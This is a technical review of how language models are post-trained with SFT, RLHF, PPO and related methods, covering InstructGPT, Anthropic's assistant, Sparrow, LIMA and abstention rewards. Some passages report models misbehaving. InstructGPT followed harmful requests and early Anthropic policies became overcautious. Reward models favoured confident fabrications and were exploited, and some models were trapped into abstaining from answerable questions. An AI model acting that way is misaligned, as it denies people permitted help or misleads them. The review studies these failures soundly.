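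The third stage was PPO. It started from a model that had made two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in, and it used about 256,000 rollouts. The objective added one term to the usual reward and KL penalty:

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

This term rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The team used $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$, with eight pretraining examples for every rollout. "InstructGPT" refers to models trained with this term, and "PPO models" below refers to those trained with $\gamma = 0$.

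### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the InstructGPT models to customers. In one example, a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity and the big bang, while InstructGPT began an explanation with "People went to the moon".

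For the main evaluation, labellers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They liked plain GPT-3's answers least. Adding a good prompt with worked examples helped considerably. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for such a prompt, and the one with the highest reward model score was used. SFT improved the answers again, and PPO improved them further. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to these ratings.

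When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a good prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This preference reflects how well the small model followed instructions and doesn't mean it knew as much.

InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model in about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang's team also trained two 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, one on about a million examples from the FLAN dataset and the other on about a million from T0. The FLAN version won only 30% of comparisons with the SFT model and the T0 version 27%, and labellers rated both about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt. InstructGPT beat the FLAN version in 78% of direct comparisons and the T0 version in 79%.

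All three of the losing models used SFT, so the large gap among them came from their data. About 13,000 demonstrations of what customers wanted were more useful than a million examples from academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their customers' requests, while text generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Did the method or the data make the difference?

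The 73% win rate over SFT is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it is often taken to be, because the two models did not have the same data. InstructGPT had the demonstrations plus rankings for 33,000 prompts. Ouyang's team did not test how well SFT would have done if the labellers had spent their ranking time writing more demonstrations. The book-summary project had made a similar comparison, and RLHF did better, but only for summaries of single passages.

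The prompts also came from different sources. Customers wrote only 1,430 of the SFT prompts, but more than 26,000 of the ranking prompts and all of the PPO prompts. Since customers also wrote the test prompts, the reinforcement learning stage used far more prompts like those in the evaluation. The short demonstrations may also have limited the SFT model's performance. In a separate test of toxic language, labellers liked its continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate text.

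Some evidence suggests that InstructGPT learned more than the tastes of the 40 people who labelled its training data. New labellers who had produced none of that data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the rest 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. But the new labellers came from the same two companies as the original ones, so they don't represent the public.

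### Truthfulness, toxicity and the alignment tax

On tasks that require the model to use only the information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. The evidence on general truthfulness is weaker. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, an automatic grader judged 69% of InstructGPT's answers to be both true and informative, against 27% for the SFT model and 25% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this grader overstated the gains, and they describe the improvement in human evaluations as small but significant.

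InstructGPT wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, and about the same amount without that instruction. When researchers prompted the models to write biased and offensive text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's because it had learned to follow instructions. On two tests of social bias, it did no better than GPT-3.

The new training also made the models worse at some academic tasks, an effect known as the alignment tax. The figures below are for 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

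| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

PPO without the pretraining term did worst on all four tests, but SFT also lowered scores and accounted for most of the loss on DROP. Part of that loss probably came from format, because the SFT model scored as well as GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt included worked examples. Adding the pretraining term recovered much of what PPO had lost and raised the HellaSwag score above its original level. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the default did not restore the DROP and SQuADv2 scores, and it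 greatly reduced the reward.

SFT and reinforcement learning took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO with the pretraining term, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. Reinforcement learning therefore took about 12 times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2% as much as pretraining. OpenAI concluded from the small share of computation and data that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which is plausible but not proved by the small amount of training.

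InstructGPT's training also carried over to some requests that its data hardly covered. It could answer questions about computer code and write a story in French about a time-travelling frog. Given the same story request in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

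### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and the model followed most instructions even when they were harmful, such as a request for tips on stealing from a grocery shop. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aimed to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply so that the reward model could learn to score it lower.

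The crowdworkers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic let them decide what the two words meant. It checked the quality of their writing but did not select them for agreement with its researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

Anthropic used no human-written demonstrations at this stage. It applied PPO directly to a context-distilled model, with a KL penalty so small that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. RLHF therefore does not require an SFT stage on demonstrations, although Anthropic did not start from a raw base model, since context distillation had already taught the model to imitate an assistant.

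Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A reward model trained only on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other, since the most helpful reply to someone asking how to rob a bank is also the most harmful. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two kinds of comparison better.

Some early policies became so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored very well on red-teaming prompts. Crowdworkers also always continued red-teaming conversations from the more harmful reply, so the data contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the problem and try to change the person's mind. The team partly corrected the behaviour by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

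### Updating the reward model every week

The Atari experiments had shown that a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the behaviour people have judged. Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one and checked it with the other. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. This method can miss errors that both reward models share.

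To address this, they kept collecting comparisons. For about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week. They ran several versions at the same time to keep the answers varied. Predicting the crowdworkers' choices became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between answers from the earliest models, but only 67% of choices between answers from the latest.

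Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant, but it had also benefited from 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test for helpfulness. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project, and the other used the same number drawn equally from the early, middle and late periods. Crowdworkers preferred the policy that used data from all three periods. The middle period's answers came from rejection sampling rather than from RLHF policies, so the test is evidence for the benefit of fresher and better comparisons in general, not of weekly updates alone.

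### An alignment bonus

Bai and colleagues found an alignment tax only in their smaller models. After RLHF, their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better on most academic tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. The larger models also improved modestly at programming, although hardly any of the human feedback concerned code. Giving the original code model a good prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

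The scores of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter PPO model had fallen on several tests, so size alone can't explain the difference. The two companies used mostly different tests. Anthropic's were largely multiple-choice, while OpenAI's scores fell most on translation and reading comprehension, where the model has to write out an answer in the expected form.

In another comparison, crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to professional writers' about 57% of the time, though the same model also gave replies insisting that five is greater than seven. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into the 57% figure, because many of the questions were easy and some of the conversations were unrealistic.

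They also doubted that human feedback could make a model honest. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. In one test about American presidential elections, the reward model scored a confident explanation with subtle mistakes far above an admission of ignorance. The reward does not discourage errors that are too subtle for people to notice.

### Written rules and AI feedback

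DeepMind asked raters more specific questions when training Sparrow, the assistant described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including bans on threats and on hateful or insulting comments. Some participants chose the better of several replies, as in other RLHF projects, and their choices trained a preference model. Others tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and judged whether it had. Those judgements trained a second model to detect violations, and reinforcement learning then used both models. Rating each rule separately shows what was wrong with a reply, which a single overall preference does not.

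Sparrow could also search the web. It wrote a query, and software sent it to Google and added a fragment of a web page to the conversation before Sparrow replied. Users could see this fragment, which served as evidence for the reply. On factual questions, the evidence supported the reply 78% of the time. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of cases.

Anthropic then replaced some of the human judges with a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., December 2022) describes training an assistant to be harmless using a short list of written principles and no human labels for harmfulness. In the first stage, a model answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against one of the principles, and rewrote them. The team then ran SFT on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the team used these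 judgements to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. This second stage became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

People still wrote the principles and compared responses for helpfulness. The resulting assistant tended to explain why it objected to a request, which earlier assistants had not learned to do from the red-teaming data. AI judgements are much cheaper than human ones, but they can reproduce the judging model's mistakes on a large scale.

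### ChatGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022, but these were not the PPO models from Ouyang's experiments. OpenAI said in a footnote to the announcement that it had used a "similar but slightly different training method". Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered that year, was trained by SFT on human demonstrations and on the model's own highly rated answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used PPO and a reward model, and was not released until November. Scale had supplied some of OpenAI's labellers and had an interest in promoting RLHF, but its account follows OpenAI's own list of models. For much of the year in which RLHF became famous, OpenAI's customers were therefore using a model trained by imitation, with human ratings used to select which of its own answers it imitated.

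OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in the same month as text-davinci-003. OpenAI (2022) says that it trained ChatGPT the way it had trained InstructGPT, with changes to suit conversation. Human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could consult replies suggested by a model. OpenAI combined these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to the same format, and ran SFT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series. To collect data for the reward model, it had trainers talk to the chatbot, then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It then trained the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times.

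The announcement gives no results for a version trained by SFT alone. ChatGPT also differed from earlier models in its conversational format and in being free to use, so its popularity is poor evidence for the benefits of reinforcement learning in particular.

OpenAI said where it thought each method had fallen short. It attributed ChatGPT's long-winded answers partly to trainers who preferred replies that looked comprehensive, and partly to overoptimization. It also admitted that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised training had a different problem, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. When a trainer confidently states a fact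 the model never learned, the model learns to sound equally confident when it has to guess.

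## How far can demonstrations alone take an assistant?

The fault OpenAI found in supervised training comes from the demonstrations, because the trainer knew things the model did not. Better-chosen demonstrations might avoid it. In 2023, two research groups argued that a strong base model needs very few examples, and no reinforcement learning, to become a good assistant.

### One thousand examples

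In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model, on 1,000 prompts and answers. They wanted varied prompts but answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They accepted only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10. Users had therefore already voted for many of the demonstrations, so human preferences did enter the training, as a filter on the data.

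Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the assistants of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of prompts, Claude's for 46%, Bard's for 58% and text-davinci-003's for 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model the team had trained from the same LLaMA base on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples. The team graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked.

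In further tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on varied questions worked better than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve results.

Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

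The comparison with other assistants is weaker support than it looks. The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, and crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4 outright for 57% of prompts. The commercial assistants also had different base models, so LIMA's win over text-davinci-003 shows that SFT on a good base model can beat an RLHF product, but not whether RLHF would have improved LIMA. Only the comparison with Alpaca used the same base model, and it compared two sets of demonstrations.

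### Three examples in a prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested URIAL, a method that uses no fine-tuning. They placed a description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before each request and had a base model continue the text. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average grades.

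| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

Lin and colleagues also looked at what fine-tuning had changed. They generated answers with the chat version of Llama 2 7B and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the models differed mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the difference was largest near the start of an answer.

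These percentages understate the change. At every position, the base model was continuing text the chat model had written, so the chat model's earlier choices guided its predictions. Nearly 8% of a 250-token answer is also about 20 tokens, and a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues modelled the style of the three examples on ChatGPT's answers, including its frequent use of lists, which they suspect it learned from its reward model. Once RLHF has shown which style people like, a few demonstrations can apparently pass that style on. Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a replacement for fine-tuning in every case. Open models remained well behind OpenAI's on coding and mathematics, with or without URIAL.

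### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, developers of open models hoped that if a few examples could pass on an assistant's style, many more might pass on its abilities, so they fine-tuned their models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

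About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, which surprised the researchers. On standard tests of knowledge and programming, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

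| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The crowdworkers were responding to style. When ChatGPT had written a list, the base model also wrote one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitator's answers to be authoritative in tone, against 57% of the base model's. When asked how one type of reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the substance was completely wrong. A crowdworker without specialist knowledge or plenty of time would miss the errors. The researchers had also left out coding prompts, which crowdworkers could not judge reliably, so the ratings did not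 cover one of the imitators' weak areas.

The trends were the same when GPT-4 was the judge. This casts some doubt on the earlier results, since Zhou and colleagues relied on crowdworkers and GPT-4, and Lin and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4.

But the study is not evidence that reinforcement learning would have done better, because Gudibande and colleagues did not try RLHF on the same LLaMA models. They attribute most of the gap to ChatGPT's stronger base model. Larger base models improved both the ratings and the test scores, while more imitation data improved neither. These results agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the last row of the table fits it less well, because about 6,000 demonstrations of the right kind closed more than half of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT on that test.

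### Measuring what a base model already has

The hypothesis is hard to test because Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" exactly. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) took it to mean that a model has only style left to learn. It compared Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with others fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The task-specific examples worked far better, so general examples of good style could not replace training on the task.

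Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measurable definition. They ask how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it has free access to the base model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a few changes to the model's parameters. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information was already in the model.

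The programs were very short. Without adaptation, none of the three base models solved more than 30% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and larger programs hardly improved on that.

In these experiments, full post-training made good performance much easier to reach. Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score before post-training, while afterward anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training also raised the best score the team could get from a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Part of this effect may come from the post-training data, which included training problems from the same set. The measured lengths are also only upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. Even so, the results support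 a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which a little information produces much of the improvement but not all of it.

### When errors compound

Beyond these results about how much demonstrations teach in practice, there are also arguments that imitation is limited in principle, however good the examples are. The oldest is that once a model strays from its demonstrations, further errors follow. This argument comes from research on control tasks such as driving, and Jiang and colleagues point out that SFT has the same problem.

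Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed how an imitator's mistakes accumulate in 2011. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations that the expert's demonstrations cover. If it recovers from every mistake at once, it makes about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes in a task of $T$ steps. If it never recovers and every later step is wrong too, the total can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$. With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.1 with immediate recovery and about 5 with none. For a task of 200 steps, these figures rise to 0.2 and about 19.

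Their remedy was to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. This is still supervised learning, so the argument is against off-policy data, not the SFT loss.

The quadratic figure is also a worst case. A model that has written a clumsy sentence can usually write a normal one next, whereas a car that has left the road may not get back. LIMA gives a rough idea of the size of the problem for a chatbot. It was trained only on single questions and answers, and in 6 of 10 live conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training data, failed replies fell from 15 of 42 to 1 of 46.

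### Learning what to avoid

Yoav Goldberg (2023), a researcher in language processing, wrote an essay on why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations. One common argument is that SFT penalises good answers for being worded differently, but this did not convince him, since SFT works well in practice. He found the argument from negative feedback stronger. A careless teacher who only gives examples may leave out the one that would correct a learner's mistaken rule. For instance, if every refusal in the demonstrations concerns weapons, a model may learn to refuse questions about weapons instead of dangerous requests. A model that is also told when its own answers are wrong can discover the mistake.

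LIMA's training data contained 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

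More demonstrations can reduce such failures. Gudibande and colleagues' models wrote less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they imitated its refusals. The best evidence that negative feedback adds something comes from reasoning problems with automatically checked answers. Jiang and colleagues describe experiments in which training that penalised wrong answers without rewarding right ones often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning.

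### Training a model to answer what it does not know

Goldberg considered a different argument decisive and credited it to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. It expands on an objection OpenAI had raised when it released ChatGPT. According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman gave two examples in a 2023 talk. A demonstration that gives the genre of Star Wars as "Sci-Fi" is harmless, because the model learned this fact in pretraining and is being trained to use it. But if a demonstration names the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that film was not in the pretraining data, the model learns to produce a title even when it has no information to base it on.

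Conversely, if the demonstrated answer is "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, the model learns to withhold information. The people who write demonstrations cannot tell which questions the model can answer. Schulman predicted that training smaller models to copy ChatGPT would make them invent more facts, because they have less knowledge than ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model answers from its own knowledge and loses reward when it invents something, so it can learn the limits of that knowledge. Goldberg concluded that truthful answers require reinforcement learning, by which he meant any training that scores the model's own answers.

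Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the first half of this argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts and sampled 17 answers per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

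The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best score on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm to accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. The decline was roughly linear in the number of unknown facts learned. For a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit of guessing.

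So Schulman's mechanism is real, at least for one model and short answers. But the same experiments weaken Goldberg's conclusion, because SFT could prevent most of the damage by stopping early or removing the unknown facts. Replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know" also helped. In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training no longer reduced it. The model declined about 41% of the questions.

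Sampling a model's answers gives a usable estimate of what it knows, which Goldberg had assumed nobody could tell. The method takes a lot of computation; Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to classify their dataset. Applying the method to long answers would be harder because they mix many facts.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

The second half of the argument, that reinforcement learning discourages invention, depends on the reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that base models can be expected to make errors before any fine-tuning. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead. But if a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong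 answer and "I don't know", guessing is always the better choice, because even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this kind of grading.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains from answering when

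$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t.$$

The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues write about tests, but the same arithmetic applies to rewards in training.

Experiments with checked answers confirm that the reward affects how often a model abstains. In *TruthRL* (2025), a reward that treated wrong answers and abstentions alike quickly reduced abstention to almost zero, while a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong answers preserved it. *KARL* (2026) found that a right-or-wrong reward made a model more accurate but stopped it from ever abstaining, so it still gave many false answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. After this training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before,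 abstained on 55% of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

A reward model trained on human comparisons does not reliably supply such a penalty. The Decoder reports that Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but gave no useful signal of how much better or more correct the preferred answer was. Labellers often lack the information to check a statement, so RLHF can reward a confidently stated fabrication, as Anthropic's reward model did in the test about presidential elections.

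Even when a program checks the answers, a penalty can make a model abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of −0.5, a small IBM model, Granite 3.3 2B, almost never abstained, and with a reward of 0.3 it abstained on every question. The somewhat larger Qwen-3-4B did better at 0.3, abstaining on 41% of questions and answering 10.3% incorrectly, down from 32.5%.

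*KARL* calls this state an "abstention trap" and describes how a model can get stuck in it. GRPO scores each answer against others to the same question. Suppose that early in training a model gives seven wrong answers to a hard question and abstains once. The abstention has the best score, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. Once it abstains every time, all the scores are equal and it learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have found the right answer with practice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. But the trap is not inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained models to follow stated confidence thresholds and largely preserved their general abilities.

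Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to abstain if the model rarely or never does so beforehand. In the study with the medical questions, rewarding "I don't know" did not reduce false answers to open-ended questions, because the model said it too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. Goldberg anticipated this problem in 2023 and suggested first using SFT on examples of "I don't know", so that the model would sometimes give that answer and reinforcement learning could reward it.

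## Why is reinforcement learning harder to run stably?

Changing a single reward can greatly change what a model learns from reinforcement learning, as when Granite 3.3 2B went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. SFT is less prone to such swings because developers choose the target answers before training starts, so a bad update cannot change the data the model sees next. Every token in those answers also provides a training signal, and developers can stop training when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise.

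In reinforcement learning, the data come from the model being trained, which keeps changing, and most of the signal is one score per answer. A rising score may only mean that the model exploits errors in the reward model. For these reasons, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF "is not just supervised fine-tuning with a different loss".

### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and video games. With a language model, one step goes as follows:

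1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The software uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage, meaning how much better the answer went than expected from that point.
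4. The software raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the rest, usually making several passes over the same answers before it samples new ones.

The usual estimate of the advantage adds up the value model's surprises:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the value model's prediction before token $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that token, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a three-token answer earns a score of 1 at the end, and the value model predicts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 before the three tokens. With no discounting and no KL penalty, the surprises are −0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. If $\lambda = 0$, these are also the advantages, so training makes the first token less likely even though the answer scored well. If $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is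 the final score minus the prediction, which gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and all three tokens become more likely. A low $\lambda$ relies on an accurate value model, while a high $\lambda$ adds noise from the random sampling of later tokens.

PPO then limits the update. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

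With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, there is no further gain from lowering the probability below 0.08. The limit works in only one direction, so if an update mistakenly lowers the probability of a token with a positive advantage, the objective still pushes it back up.

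Schulman and colleagues compared versions of this objective on seven simulated-robot tasks, scaling the results so that an untrained policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39 because training on one task made the policy perform much worse than it had at the start.

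Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, in the RLHF Book, calls PPO the most complex algorithm it covers. PPO for a language model keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. With 7 billion parameters per model and two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes, compared with 14 for SFT. Training updates the policy and the value model, so both also need memory for their gradients.

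### Noise, details and moving data

The algorithm has to spread an answer's single score over all its tokens. If a good answer contains one wrong sentence, that sentence can become more likely along with the rest. Such errors average out over many rollouts, but each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best update. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, consider this a key cause of unstable training on human preferences. They also argue that dividing the reward as finely as possible can make the problem worse, because people's judgements of whole answers contain little information about single tokens. Their method divides the reward among sentences first and then, within limits, among each sentence's tokens. They report that it made training more stable.

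The noise also shows up between runs. Runs that differ only in the strength of the KL penalty should have a predictable trade-off between reward and distance from the SFT model. But in the RLHF experiments in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the final reward did not rise steadily with distance, which suggests substantial statistical noise in training.

Small software details can determine whether a run works. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries with a family of open models, and much of its contribution is a record of the implementation choices that made this possible. *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl*, a post about a popular training library, describes a much simpler test. The reward was the negative of the number of tokens in the answer, so the best policy was to stop immediately. Any working algorithm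 should learn this within a handful of steps, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with the library's default numerical precision did not.

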